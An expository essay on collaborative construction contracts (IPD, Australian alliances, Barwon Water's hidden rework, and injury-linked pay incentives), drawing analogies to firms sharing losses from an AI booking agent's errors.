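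People who have worked on IPD projects are much more positive. Cheng (2015), in *IPD*, a report for the University of Minnesota, surveyed 108 participants in 59 projects. ENR reported that more than 80% thought IPD teams performed better than others, including 60% who said "significantly better". It also reported that about 90% were likely to use IPD again on a similar project. About 10% said that IPD had delivered worse value. Some of the dissatisfied complained that one weak firm could disrupt the whole team, which is a drawback of tying everyone's profit together.

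The survey took four to six minutes and asked for opinions, not counts of defects or injuries. It also did not ask about liability waivers. An association founded to promote IPD sponsored it, and people who had a good experience may have been more likely to reply. The survey is decent evidence that most participants liked working this way, which matters when recruiting firms, but it can't show whether the buildings had fewer defects.

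No American study since 2020 appears to have separated the effect of the contract from the effects of a well-integrated team or a careful owner. A hospital group planning 20 similar clinics could do it. The group would choose builders it trusted for all 20, bring them in at the start of design, and then randomly pick ten clinics to get a shared profit pool. The same outside inspectors would check every clinic at handover and again three years later. Twenty clinics would be too few to learn much about serious injuries, but they might be enough to detect a large difference in defects.

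## What Australian governments learned from public works alliances

El Asmar and colleagues had only eight IPD projects to study. Australian governments had far more evidence from alliances, which by 2009 accounted for about a third of their infrastructure projects by value. They mostly studied cost rather than defects or injuries, but their lessons about setting a target apply to any contract that shares savings.

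### From North Sea oil to public works

The oil company BP first used alliances in the North Sea in the early 1990s, as an extension of partnering. The first two Australian alliances, in 1994, were also oil and gas projects, Wandoo and East Spar, according to the law firm CMS. Wandoo's owner wanted to reduce development costs, share the risk of delays and overruns, and tie up fewer of its own managers. Public agencies then adopted the method for roads, railways and water works, while private companies' use of it hardly grew. Between 2004 and 2009, road, rail and water alliances in four states were worth A$32 billion.

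The main decisions in an alliance must be unanimous, so the owner has no casting vote like Sutter's, although many Australian owners reserved some powers for themselves. The "no blame" clause in alliance contracts also rules out more claims than Sutter's form did. *Performance of Project Alliancing in Australasia* (Walker, Harley and Mills, 2015) describes the parties as unable to sue each other unless someone has clearly broken the law or been grossly negligent.

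### The 2009 benchmarking study

The treasuries of Victoria, New South Wales, Queensland and Western Australia wanted to know whether alliances gave taxpayers value for money. Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance published the resulting study, *In Pursuit of Additional Value*, in 2009. The consultancy Evans & Peck and the University of Melbourne did the research. Some of the consultants had worked on alliances in the study, so Evans & Peck had its findings peer reviewed internally.

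The researchers first asked participants to rate their own alliances, and received replies from 46 of the 71 they approached. Owners judged that the alliance had met or exceeded its requirements in about 95% of their ratings, and firms did so in 97% of theirs. Nearly all respondents also thought no other method would have produced a better result.

Because people tend to rate their own work generously, the researchers then examined 14 of these alliances through interviews and project documents, deliberately including some that had gone badly. The table applies the average cost changes to a project that a government had approved at A$100 million.

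| Stage | Average change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Business case, on which the government approves the project | | A$100 million |
| Target cost first agreed with the firms | 35–45% higher | About A$140 million |
| Final target, after changes to the work | A further 5–10% | About A$150 million |
| Actual cost | 0.5% below the final target | About A$149 million |

An alliance could therefore report finishing slightly under its target even though the project had cost 50% more than the government expected. *Comparing Cost Uplift in Infrastructure Delivery Methods* (Wood, 2010), by a co-leader of the study, shows that all 14 projects cost more than their business cases estimated, ten of them by between 25% and 95%.

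Costs rose from the business case by about 20% on conventional projects and by 5 to 10% on public-private partnerships, in which private firms usually also finance the project. These figures come from other studies, and the comparison is rough. Governments tended to choose alliances for risky projects that they had not yet planned in detail, so the first estimates may have been too low. Lahdenperä (2017), in *Towards a Coherent Theory of Project Alliancing*, similarly objects that the 2009 study leaves the effect of each project's particular difficulties unclear.

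The other results were better. Work started months earlier than it could have under conventional contracts, and most projects met their completion dates. The alliances also coped well with surprises and major changes to the work. No dispute between an owner and the firms had to be resolved outside the alliance, but most of the contracts had no procedure for that, and the parties had given up most of their rights to sue.

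Owners generally rated quality and safety as above expectations or "game breaking", but there is reason to discount these ratings. According to the Department of Treasury and Finance, participants believed their alliances had achieved outstanding results, but the researchers, who strictly counted only things nobody had done before, found little sign of any. The study did not compare defects or injuries with those on conventional projects, so it is not good evidence that alliances were safer.

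### Why a loose target looks like good work

Suppose a competent team could build a pumping station for about A$100 million. The firms' agreed profit is A$10 million, and they gain half of any saving or lose half of any overrun, up to their full profit. This even split was the most common in Australia, and the formula works as it did in the Sutter example.

| Team and target | Target | Actual cost | Reported result | Firms' profit | Owner pays in total |
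|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team, fair target | A$100m | A$98m | 2% under | A$11m | A$109m |
| Careless team, fair target | A$100m | A$110m | 10% over | A$5m | A$115m |
| Careless team, loose target | A$120m | A$110m | 8% under | A$15m | A$125m |

With a loose target, the careless team reports a bigger saving than the careful one and earns more, while the owner pays A$16 million more for the same pumping station. The firms earn 50 cents for each dollar added to the target, the same as for each dollar cut from the cost, and raising the target is usually easier. A loose target can also hide faults. The careless team might have spent the extra A$10 million on rework and still finished under budget.

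In most Australian alliances, the owner chose firms for their experience and attitude, then negotiated the target cost with them alone. The firms knew more about costs than the officials they negotiated with. Builders had often started work on site before the parties agreed the target, which made it very hard for the owner to walk away. Sometimes the same lawyer advised both sides. Owners were also competing for scarce builders during a construction boom, and many builders had said they would only join alliances that did not select on price.

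The Department of Treasury and Finance presents one suspicious pattern, though none of this proves that the targets were loose. An estimate for a large project combines hundreds or thousands of uncertain items, such as days lost to rain, so actual costs would normally miss it by up to 10 or 20%. Yet according to Wood, 12 of the 14 alliances finished between 3% below their final target and 2% above it. The researchers called such close agreement statistically improbable. They thought alliances had probably adjusted their targets as the real costs became clear, failed to keep early savings, or spent savings on extra work because a large saving would have made the target look too high. They could not confirm any of these explanations.

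### Competing targets and independent estimators

Many alliances had an independent estimator, an outside expert who checked that the target was reasonable. The estimator often reported to the whole alliance rather than to the owner, worked for a small fee and came under pressure to accept the firms' figure. Some estimators checked the prices of labour and materials but not whether the project needed so much of them. The Department of Treasury and Finance recommended that the owner hire the estimator directly. The estimator would also review the design and building method, prepare a separate estimate, and explain any difference from the firms' target and the business case.

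The study's main recommendation was to make price competition the default. The owner pays two teams to develop a design and a target cost, then chooses between them on price and quality. Only two of the 14 alliances had done this. Their targets were about 5 to 10% lower because site overheads, design costs and profit margins were all lower. Setting the target also cost less, even with two teams to pay, because the owner had defined the project better, fixed the timetable and could cap what it paid each team.

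Critics argued that competing targets would damage collaboration. While two teams compete, the owner has to treat them equally and cannot work as closely with either. Each team has to commit good engineers for months, though only one team wins the job. To win, a team may also set aside too little money for risks and later press for changes that raise the target. The researchers found no sign of lasting harm, and owners saw no difference in how well the teams worked together after selection. The competition did take much more of the owners' management time. With only two cases, harm to collaboration could easily have gone unnoticed, but the critics offered even less evidence.

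Victoria published new guidance in 2010, and a national version followed in 2011, according to the publication history in the Department of Infrastructure and Regional Development's *Key Risk Areas and Trade-Offs* (2015). The same department's *National Alliance Contracting Guidelines* (2015) include a standard alliance contract, which the 2009 study had called for. Walker and colleagues report that governments shifted towards competing targets and that the number of alliances fell. They do not compare costs before and after the shift, so it is unclear how much money the shift saved. The Australian guidelines have since become the basis for the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Alliance Agreement* (2025), a model contract for its member countries.

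The travel agency would have the same difficulty if it shared losses with OpenAI and HubSpot. The three might estimate that the booking agent will damage 50 records a month and agree that everyone gets a bonus if it damages fewer. If a well-run agent would damage only 10, they would get a bonus even for a careless one that damages 30. OpenAI and HubSpot probably know much more than the agency about how often such agents fail, so the agency shouldn't rely on their estimate alone. It could also ask a rival of HubSpot to propose a figure, or pay an outside tester to measure the error rate before anyone signs.

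### Later surveys and the alliances that overran

Walker and colleagues combined telephone surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012, covering 61 recently completed alliances, all but two of them in Australia. The alliances finished an average of 4% below their final target. Results ranged from 34% under to 31% over, a much wider spread than among the 14 earlier cases, so the suspiciously accurate results of the 2009 study may not be typical of alliances.

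Walker and colleagues argue that these targets were not too generous, since the alliances had prepared their budgets by the usual procedures. This defence is weak because the 2009 study had criticised those same procedures. Where the final cost was more than 15% under the target, managers mostly said that the amount of work had changed. Walker and colleagues accept that this could mean either an inflated estimate at the start or a team that found a smarter way to do the job. The survey also measured costs against the *final* target, so it missed any increase before that point. The managers who answered it were judging their own projects, and most belonged to an association that promoted alliancing.

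Overruns were less common but could be large. One alliance finished 31% over its final target, and two took about 60% longer than planned. Managers attributed the cost overruns to added work, slow approvals (especially for heritage sites), high prices during the boom and designs that proved harder than expected. The paper does not match these reasons to individual projects, but a no-blame clause does little to address most of them.

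Two of the 14 alliances in the 2009 study also ended more than 10% over their final targets. Wood's list of cases identifies them only as a water project in Victoria, which was also late, and a rail project in Queensland, which was not. Both negotiated their targets without competition, but so did most of the successful alliances. Wood does not explain what went wrong, and the promise of confidentiality that persuaded firms to share their figures makes it hard for others to learn from the failures. Surveys of completed projects would also miss any alliance that broke up before its project was finished.

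A target can also be too tight, as it was at the American hospital that Ballard and colleagues studied. Either way, the final result is a poor measure of how well the firms worked.

### A road tunnel in Finland

By contrast, the target cost of the Tampere Road Tunnel, which Lahdenperä studied, went down. The project put a stretch of highway into twin 2.3-kilometre tunnels under the centre of Tampere. Two public owners, two design firms and one builder formed the alliance. The owners chose the firms on their ability and fee rather than on a full price for the tunnel.

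The earlier plan would have cost €204 million, adjusted for inflation and missing items. The alliance spent about a year developing the design and agreed a target of €180 million, 12% less. The original work finally cost slightly less than the target, and the tunnel opened in November 2016, half a year early. The alliance also reported a clearly better safety record than the industry average.

The owners kept some bargaining power. They set a tight budget, which the competing teams examined before the owners chose a team, and they could end the arrangement if the design phase did not produce an acceptable target. The builder's fee was also more or less fixed, so it had little to gain from making the project bigger. These protections did less harm to collaboration than paying two teams to develop rival targets would have. But most of the results come from the alliance's own reports, and the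 saving is only as reliable as the €204 million estimate.

Lahdenperä also interviewed all eight members of the alliance's leadership team and asked them to map out what made an alliance work and how much each feature contributed. Shared risk contributed the most, about 20% of the total. Choosing firms on ability was also one of the main features, while involving the builder early and having the owners participate contributed about 10% each. The last interviews took place before the main construction phase, so these weights partly reflect what the leaders expected. Even so, people who had chosen to work in an alliance attributed most of its value to features other than shared risk.

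## How the Barwon Water Alliance found its hidden rework

Researchers studied faults rather than cost at the Barwon Water Alliance in Victoria. Between 2009 and 2013 the alliance delivered 129 projects worth A$375 million, including pipelines, pumping stations, tanks and treatment plants. By 2011 rework was delaying projects by an average of three weeks, yet the contractors had filed no non-conformance reports.

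Love, Ackermann and colleagues (2016) describe in *Praxis of Rework Mitigation in Construction* how the alliance discovered its hidden rework and what it did next. They held 26 interviews, read the alliance's documents, visited sites and sat in on workshops.

### Who shared the gains

Three organisations formed the alliance: the water authority, an engineering consultancy and a large contractor, John Holland. Parties like these normally share the pool in an alliance, but at Barwon they did little of the building. John Holland managed the projects and invited smaller firms to tender for the construction of each one. These firms did about 90% of the work, according to the Australian Water Association's *How much is rework costing your water business*.

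The smaller contractors were apparently outside the profit pool. At first the alliance chose them on price, and they asked it for extra money through "variations", as builders do under ordinary contracts. Pooled profit and the no-blame promise therefore covered the managers and designers but not most of the people laying the pipes. A firm whose crew had joined a pipe badly had the same reasons to keep quiet as on any conventional project.

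The pool also bore little of the cost of rework. By 2011 rework had cost the alliance more than A$1 million in items such as management and supervision. The alliance expected its own costs to pass A$3 million by the end of the programme, and the contractors' costs to be at least five times as large. The pool would so have carried at most about a sixth of the loss, which may help explain why the alliance took two and a half years to act.

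### A count of zero

The alliance's managers knew about the faults from their own inspections, not from contractors' reports. The first projects were also nearing the end of their two-year defects period, during which a builder must normally fix faults that appear after handover. On a single building, the firms would probably have divided the pool by then. Barwon's programme was only half finished, so the alliance could still gain by fixing the cause. An AI agent in continuous use is more like this kind of programme than like a single building.

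Another contractor's records show how implausible Barwon's count of zero was. For *The Costs of Rework*, Love, Smith and colleagues (2018) obtained the files of an Australian contractor that had logged 19,605 cases of rework on 346 projects, about 57 per project. Barwon's projects were small, averaging under A$3 million, but a programme losing three weeks per project must have had plenty of rework to report. Good work might explain the low counts on American IPD projects, but it could not explain a count of zero at Barwon.

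Love, Ackermann and colleagues say people kept quiet about rework mainly because they feared blame and damage to their firm's reputation. People also regarded rework as normal, so it hardly seemed worth reporting. Even John Holland, which was in the pool, had a reason not to report rework, because its parent organisation took such reports as a sign of poor management. The alliance had worked hard to get people to report safety and environmental incidents, and that reporting had improved, but nobody had made the same effort for rework.

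The missing reports make the cost of rework hard to estimate. The Australian Water Association reports that it would have totalled A$17 million, or about 4.5% of the budget, if the alliance had done nothing, which is close to the alliance's own estimate. *The Costs of Rework* reports an average of 0.39% of contract value across 98 projects with complete figures. Part of the gap arises because the Barwon estimate includes supervision as well as repairs. Contractors' records also omit any rework that their staff conceal, so 0.39% is probably too low.

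### From preventing errors to managing them

Love and Matthews, in *There is Strength in Numbers*, distinguish two attitudes to mistakes. *Error prevention* tries to stop mistakes from happening and treats each one as a failure. *Error management* begins once a mistake has happened, and aims to find it quickly, limit the damage and make a repeat less likely. Speed matters because a badly joined pipe takes minutes to fix in an open trench and days once someone has resurfaced the road above it. The two attitudes can work together, but Love, Smith and Teo (2018), in *Putting into practice error management theory*, describe Barwon as an alliance that had to unlearn error prevention before it could adopt error management.

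The change began when the respected alliance manager set out to remove the fear of failure and provided extra resources for dealing with problems. Staff had been ignoring the alliance's bulky manuals, so each team leader mapped how their team actually worked. The resulting 120 flow charts linked to the forms people needed, which made it easier to record a fault. The managers also cut the performance measures, which the team had struggled to understand, from 21 to eight.

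Next, the alliance surveyed the contractors to find out where rework occurred, and they named pipe bedding, joints and fittings, surveying and concrete. An independent facilitator ran forums where contractors could discuss what had gone wrong without a client's manager leading the conversation. The alliance began choosing contractors for their ability as well as their price, and assigned a full-time supervisor from John Holland to any it considered high-risk. Its design engineers, who had sometimes drawn things that were difficult to build, now had to visit sites and talk to the construction team.

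The alliance also made hiding a fault an offence in itself. Contractors signed a code of conduct card listing actions it would not tolerate, such as falsely signing a quality document or failing to report a non-conformance immediately. The message was not entirely consistent, since the training also told people to get it right "the first time, every time", and the code described rework as unacceptable. Love and colleagues also don't explain whether a contractor's reports could count against it when it tendered for the next project, which would have made honest reporting risky.

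Finally, the alliance made sure people heard about each other's mistakes. It had collected lessons before, but staff either did not use them or did not know they existed. The team began holding a workshop after each project and emailing everyone the three most important lessons. It held more than 50 workshops and logged 1,060 lessons, most of which led to some action. A separate system tracked the cost of rework and the kind of repair needed.

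### What changed

Several months after the launch, more than 60 members of the alliance met to review the results. The table combines the figures from that review with those the Australian Water Association published later.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Non-conformance reports from contractors | None | Some, but no published number |
| Average delay per project | Three weeks | None; all projects on time |
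| Contractors' requests for variations | No published number | Down by half |
| Incidents and near misses per month, 2016 study | 10 | Fewer than 3 |
| Incidents and near misses per month, Australian Water Association | 8 | 5 |
| Cost of rework to the alliance | More than A$1 million by 2011 | No published figure |

The first row matters most for the discovery of defects, and it is the vaguest. Love and colleagues write that people reported non-conformances they had previously overlooked, but not how many there were, how serious they were or how soon after the mistake they were reported. Five more reports would mean something very different from 500 more.

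The claim that rework fell by more than half rests on a count of change orders, which probably overlaps with the halving of variations. Change orders are a poor measure of rework. A change order may only mean that the owner wanted something different, which is why *The Costs of Rework* excludes them. Love and Matthews also point out that contractors can disguise rework as a change. A drop in change orders could therefore mean that there were fewer mistakes, that contractors disguised fewer of them, or that the drawings were better. All three would be improvements, but only the first is a reduction in rework.

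One set of injury figures shows a fall of more than 70% and the other a fall of less than 40%. They may cover different periods, in which case part of the early improvement could have faded. Both combine injuries with near misses, and a near miss counts only if someone reports it. The programme encouraged reporting, so a fall in the count is more convincing than it would be if people had a reason to stay quiet, as they may when their pay depends on the injury rate.

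Alongside its rework programme, the alliance also had a safety, quality and environment strategy, which included its own initiative on behaviour and accountability (Love, Teo and colleagues, 2016, *Quality and Safety in Construction*). The paper's statistical analysis measures the combined effect of the strategy and the rework programme, so it cannot show how much either contributed.

There was no control group. The alliance acted when incidents were unusually frequent, with about 30 around November and December, so some of the improvement might have come anyway. Crews should also do better on their fortieth pumping station or pipeline than on their first. Better contractors and full-time supervisors could have reduced rework even if nobody had become more willing to admit a mistake.

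Three of the study's six authors also had ties to the alliance. John Morrison runs Frontline Coach, a company that coaches construction teams and worked with the alliance, and the other two managed safety, quality and risk for the alliance. The interviewees included the safety, quality and environment manager, a post that one of these authors held. Their access is probably why the study is so frank about the zero reports, which an outsider might never have learned of. But they also had an interest in the programme's success, and the most flattering figures come from a workshop of the people who ran it.

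The alliance handed its remaining work to the water authority, Barwon Water, in 2014, as planned. Since then, all of the authority's projects have gone through open tendering under ordinary contracts, according to *Developing collaborative and less adversarial project teams through coaching* from the Get It Right Initiative (GIRI), a British industry group that campaigns to reduce construction errors. The authority inherited the flow charts and design guides, so counting the faults its contractors report now would help test whether the habit of reporting them depended on the alliance.

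### Are workers 64% more likely to be hurt during rework?

One reason to look for rework is that it is dangerous. The Australian Water Association reports that workers are 64% more likely to be injured during rework than during other duties. It attributes this to a paper Morrison co-wrote in *Production Planning & Control*, but does not give the title. The most likely source is *Reduce rework, improve safety* (Love, Teo and colleagues, 2018). But that paper is based on interviews with employees of one Australian construction company about what leads to rework and accidents. It treats the link between the two as already known, and interviews could not have produced a figure of 64%.

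The number more probably comes from Love, Teo and Morrison (2018), *Unearthing the nature and interplay of quality and safety in construction projects*. They analysed 19,314 non-conformances and 20,393 safety incidents on 569 projects, and found that non-conformances and injuries tended to rise together (p < 0.01). The correlation between rework and injuries appears to have been 0.631. Someone may have turned this into "64% more likely", though there is no direct proof. A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, not how much more dangerous one activity is than another. Project size could also explain much of the correlation, because larger projects have more workers, faults and injuries.

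Other versions of the claim are hard to reconcile with this one. The 2016 Barwon study mentions a belief within the alliance that injury was nine times as likely during rework. In *REWORK RISKS*, an article for the building trade, Worrall cites research by Morrison, Love and Teo that found injury was 70% more likely during rework, and adds that 39% of injuries happen during rework. Morrison told the Australian Water Association that 20 to 30% of incidents could happen during rework.

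A rough calculation shows how far apart these figures are. The alliance estimated that its people spent half a day a week, or about a tenth of their time, on rework. If the risk of injury per hour were 64% higher than in other work, about 15% of injuries would happen during rework. If the risk were nine times as high, the share would be 50%. A share of 39% would require the risk to be nearly six times as high. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how many hours workers spend on rework, but firms that hide rework don't record those hours.

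The link between rework and injuries is more credible than any of the multipliers. ENR's *Study confirms link between quality work and safety* describes separate American research from 2013, which found higher rates of recordable injuries on projects with more rework and defects. The research covered only 32 projects, but it used injury rates, so differences in project size distort the result less. Rework could plausibly cause injuries because it is unplanned, so crews often do it in a hurry, with few resources and around things already in place. But haste or poor management could also cause both the faults and the injuries, in which case reporting faults earlier would prevent fewer injuries than the correlation suggests.

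### Alliances that shared errors but didn't count them

Later studies looked at alliances that build railways and roads. For *Error Mastery in Alliance Transport Megaprojects*, Love and Matthews (2022) interviewed members of one alliance about how rework arose and whether they told each other about it. Members communicated well and shared what they knew about errors, but the alliance could not capture and analyse information about its rework. *There is Strength in Numbers*, by the same researchers, explains the difference. In the alliances they studied, the no-blame rule made it natural to talk about mistakes. Crews discussed the day's likely trouble spots before starting work, and supervisors met again at 2 pm. Detecting errors quickly and analysing them took deliberate effort, because construction teams do not normally do either.

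A conversation at 2 pm can prevent the same mistake the next morning, but people will discover that the same joint has failed on nine sites over two years only if someone has recorded each failure in a searchable form. Builders usually scatter this information across site diaries, instructions and punch lists.

Victoria's Level Crossing Removal Project has tried to solve this problem. The multi-billion-dollar programme uses several alliances to remove 110 level crossings, where roads cross railway lines, in Melbourne between 2015 and 2030. Love, Matthews and Fang (2025) report in *Moving Beyond a Zero Tolerance Mindset* that its alliance agreement commits the parties to a no-blame culture and joint responsibility for defects. Software connects the alliances' records, so people at one site can see errors, non-conformances, rework and safety incidents at another almost as they happen.

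Love and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet confirms that such alliances have less rework. They rely on surveys in which the firms in one alliance and its subcontractors thought that rework was lower than on conventional projects. People who have worked under both systems may well be right, but they lacked reliable records of rework to compare. Love's earlier research found no significant difference in rework costs between types of contract, although it did not include alliances. The project's software should by now hold enough data for a proper comparison, at least between its own alliances.

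### What reporting needs besides a waiver

One case in *Moving Beyond a Zero Tolerance Mindset* shows why a waiver of claims may not be enough. A subcontractor's mistake had caused a non-conformance worth more than A$100,000. The project manager told a contract administrator to split it into smaller amounts, for example under A$10,000 each, so that senior managers would not notice it. The project manager feared being disciplined, not sued, and would have feared it just as much if every firm on the project had waived its claims against the others.

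A waiver removes one reason to hide a fault, and only for the firms that sign it. At Barwon, it left out the contractors who did most of the work, and it did not protect employees from an angry boss. The rework programme partly addressed both problems through the forums and through managers who stopped treating faults as a disgrace. It also added a record of faults and a register that assigned specific people to act on them.

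A record is of little use if nobody acts on it. Railway had a customer's written report of its dangerous delete command eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, but did not change the command. Railway needed someone whose job was to look for patterns in such reports and who had the authority to get the command changed.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to what needs attention. In *The Costs of Rework*, 88 of the 19,605 cases accounted for 34% of the cost. A team that rewards people for the number of faults they report may receive hundreds of reports of minor faults and miss a serious one.

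Suppose the travel agency, HubSpot and OpenAI waived their claims against each other over the booking agent. An agency employee who had approved a deletion without reading it would still worry about being fired. A freelancer who had set up the agent's permissions would, like Barwon's contractors, have no share in the pool and no protection under the waiver. The three firms would need to extend the protection to both of them.

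The firms would have one advantage over a builder, because HubSpot's software can log every change the agent makes, whereas nobody automatically records how a crew joins a pipe. The log would record that the agent had deleted a customer, even if everyone involved kept quiet. But the firms would still depend on someone at the agency noticing that it was the wrong customer and being willing to report it.

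## What happened when alliances tied pay to injury rates

At Barwon, people kept quiet about rework mainly because they feared blame. Other Australian alliances cut firms' share of the profit when workers got hurt. Owners hoped this would make firms take safety as seriously as cost, but it also gave firms a financial reason to keep quiet about injuries.

RMIT University's *The Use of Commercial Frameworks to Drive Exceptional Health & Safety Performance* (2016), a study for the Victorian government, describes how tying pay to injury rates worked in practice. The researchers interviewed 32 people: 24 in Australia, seven in Britain and one in the United States. Thirteen worked for owners and 19 for contractors, mostly as safety, project or commercial managers. Their accounts are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

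### From bonuses to penalties

Some early alliances paid firms a bonus for safety results above an agreed minimum. Several based the bonus on a monthly score calculated from two kinds of measure. *Lagging indicators* count harm that has already happened, such as injuries that keep someone off work. *Leading indicators* count work meant to prevent harm, such as training sessions and inspections. A bad injury record could cancel the bonus.

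Later alliances dropped the bonus but kept the penalty. Owners argued that they should not pay firms extra for protecting workers, which the law already required. Firms could still share in cost savings, but they lost part of their share if the injury rate rose too high or a serious accident happened. On one project, a single death or permanent disability would have cost the firms half their fee, which ran to tens of millions of dollars. A second would have cost them nearly all the rest.

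Another contract used a sliding scale. The firms paid nothing if an injured person was unable to work for up to ten days. After that, the penalty rose by A$20,000 a day, reaching A$1 million at 60 days.

If firms incur a large penalty early in a job, they can have as little left to lose as when the profit pool is empty. Some owners therefore added a "clawback" that let firms earn back part of the lost money. On one project, firms could recover up to half of it by scoring well on four leading indicators.

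Firms can also charge the owner for the risk of a penalty. When one project grew from two sites to four, the owner doubled the maximum safety penalty from A$5 million to A$10 million. The contractor's general manager replied that A$5 million was already enough of an incentive and doubling it would not make anyone work harder. The bidders had raised their prices to cover the risk, and offered the owner a discount for returning to the smaller penalty.

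### How injuries disappeared from the count

In the RMIT University interviews, both owners and contractors described firms hiding or relabelling injuries when payment depended on injury counts. One contractor's general manager said that some contracts took away a quarter of the bonus for a single lost-time injury, and "companies become fantastic at hiding it". A contractor's safety manager reported being "put under extreme pressure to manipulate data".

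Projects could often keep an injury out of the lost-time count without falsifying a record. An owner's safety manager said that whenever a worker got hurt, someone from the project would go along to the doctor and ask for a certificate allowing some kind of work. The firm would then find the worker something to do, and the injury no longer counted as lost time. Another manager described putting injured people in the office and calling it "all sorts of things to avoid the statistic". In one case, an owner that had agreed to pay a safety incentive looked again and found a lost-time injury that the project had recorded as needing only medical treatment.

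These accounts are credible, partly because some of the contractors were admitting to practices that make their own industry look bad. Some of the examples came from ordinary contracts, so under-reporting isn't unique to alliances, but a shared pool could make it worse. Research cited in the study found that group rewards for accident-free periods can encourage under-reporting, and in a pool an honest report costs every firm money, not just the one whose worker got hurt.

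Injury rates are also a poor basis for pay because serious injuries are rare. Suppose 500 people work a total of about a million hours in a year on a site as safe as London's Olympic Park, which had 1.7 accidents per million hours. By luck alone, the site would have no accidents in about one year out of five, and three or more in about one out of four. The firms could lose a large part of their profit in the bad years without having done anything differently.

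The travel agency, HubSpot and OpenAI would have a similar problem if their pool shrank each time the booking agent wrongly deleted a customer's record. If staff restored the record within an hour, all three firms would gain by agreeing not to count the deletion.

### Counting site walks

Contractors generally preferred leading indicators, which reward safety activities rather than an absence of reported injuries. But these are easy to manipulate too. One alliance set a target for senior managers to inspect the site every month. Its general manager called the inspections "quite a plastic gesture" and said that some of the senior managers were accountants, who wandered into the areas around moving machines and had to be led away.

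After seeing this kind of problem, one project switched from counting managers' safety walks and inspections to counting the problems they found and fixed as a result. A walk that changed nothing no longer earned credit. This is a clear improvement, but a team could still meet its quota by fixing loose cables and leaving a dangerous crane for later, so someone would need to check how serious the problems were.

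Firms could also choose targets they were sure to meet. When one owner asked contractors to propose four safety measures of their own, a safety manager "picked something which I was going to do anyway". Some leading indicators also followed injuries instead of predicting them. On Victoria's Regional Rail Link, a large railway programme, researchers found that certain preventive activities increased after injuries rose, because managers were reacting to accidents. A high score could therefore mean that a site had recently had more accidents.

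In 1996, Hong Kong's government instead began setting aside about 2% of the value of its construction contracts for listed safety work, such as training and weekly safety walks, and paid only after an independent auditor had certified the work. This stopped bidders from cutting the safety budget to win the job. Between 1998 and 2007, the accident rate in Hong Kong's construction industry fell by about 76% and the death rate by about 47%. The fall in deaths is probably the more reliable figure, because deaths are much harder to hide than injuries. RMIT University warns that other changes may have caused the improvement, and critics found the scheme bureaucratic.

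### Did the contract itself matter?

Many of the owners' representatives credited alliances and similar contracts with a better safety culture. One safety director said alliances had performed more than 100% better on safety than design-build projects, though the study gives no figures to support this. Owners also said an alliance gave them a place on the management team, where they could influence safety directly, while under a design-build contract they mostly watched from outside. But not every owner agreed, and one contract manager thought there was no basis for concluding that alliances were safer.

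Contractors thought the form of contract mattered less. Several said they managed safety the same way on every job, and that safety depended on good people and a good relationship with the owner. One project manager estimated that 95 to 98% of people on a project did the same daily work whether or not it was an alliance. Managers also doubted that a penalty paid by head office had much effect on crews, although some thought it might influence smaller firms with weaker safety systems.

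Both groups had an interest in the view they held. An owner who has chosen an alliance wants to believe that it worked, and a large contractor is unlikely to admit that it protects workers less under a fixed price. But some contractors agreed with owners that a fixed price puts pressure on the safety budget. An owner's project director had seen design-build contractors employ the smallest safety teams they could get away with.

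An alliance reimburses safety costs, which removes much of that pressure, just as reimbursement made the duct checks worthwhile in the Sutter example. Reimbursement can also encourage waste. A contractor building a jetty noticed that firms on reimbursed contracts put up extra screens to catch falling tools even where they had already closed off the area below.

Early involvement probably also helps. A contractor's general manager said that switching to factory-made concrete panels could eliminate scaffolding, one of the riskier parts of a job, but only if the builder joined before the design was fixed. A contract can provide for both early involvement and reimbursement without penalizing injuries.

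### London 2012 and Crossrail

Construction contracts for the London 2012 Olympics tied some pay to safety, although RMIT University presents the programme as one of two British examples of excellent safety without safety payments. The contracts rewarded firms for finishing on time and within budget, but cut the reward if they had sacrificed safety to do so. A member of the owner's safety team could not remember the penalty ever being used.

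The owner relied mainly on other methods. It told bidders the safety standard it expected and asked what they could contribute. It required the main contractors to adopt a no-blame culture and report significant near misses, meaning events that could have hurt someone but didn't. It also surveyed workers, supervisors and managers about safety on their sites, and received almost 10,000 responses from 20 companies.

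The builders worked 62 million hours without a death, but fewer than one death would have been expected on average, because roughly two in every 100,000 British construction workers died at work each year around that time. The accident rate is stronger evidence. It was 0.17 per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.55 for the British building industry. But contractors supplied their own accident figures, and the study doesn't mention an independent check.

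Crossrail, a new railway under London, shared cost savings and overruns with its contractors but paid them nothing for safety. Instead it scored every contract, mostly on preventive work, and showed the results in a league table. Its staff also visited the sites twice a year to judge what contractors were doing beyond the minimum. Contractors competed for a high position, partly because future clients could easily find out who had done well. Money therefore still mattered, but it came from the next contract rather than from a bonus on this one. (Crossrail's own employees did receive bonuses that depended heavily on safety.)

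In the year to March 2015, Crossrail's rate of legally reportable injuries fell from 0.33 to 0.18, below its target of 0.20. The lost-time rate fell from 0.49 to 0.32 but narrowly missed its target. These are interim results from one year of a long project. A worker had died there in March 2014, shortly before that year began.

### Partnering, Christchurch and Thames Water

Collaborative contracts appear safer in three other sets of figures, but all three have gaps, and none comes from a contract known to have tied pay to injury rates.

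| Programme | Injury measure and result | Benchmark | Was reporting checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American partnering projects, 1996 study | 3 million hours without a lost-time accident | 48,000 hours, called the industry standard | Not stated |
| Christchurch rebuild, 2011–2016 | Fewer than 10 recordable injuries per million hours, and fewer than 5 by the end | Figures from a New Zealand business forum | Auditors checked performance scores; no check of injury records described |
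| Thames Water's eight2O, first 16 months | 0.08 injuries per 100,000 hours | London 2012, Crossrail and Heathrow Terminal 5 | Not stated |

The partnering figures come from the Construction Industry Institute, an American research body, and RMIT University reproduces them. They are hard to reconcile. The first suggests that lost-time accidents were about 60 times rarer than usual, yet lost work days were only 41% lower (4 compared with 6.8) and injuries needing a doctor fell by 74%. Perhaps the researchers compared the best accident-free run with an industry average. Partnering projects also usually have no shared pool.

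The Christchurch alliance is more relevant. After the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, government bodies and five contractors formed the Stronger Christchurch Infrastructure Rebuild Team (SCIRT) to repair the city's pipes, roads and bridges. The contractors shared overall gains and losses but also competed for work. Each started with a fifth of the projects, and the better performers then got a larger share.

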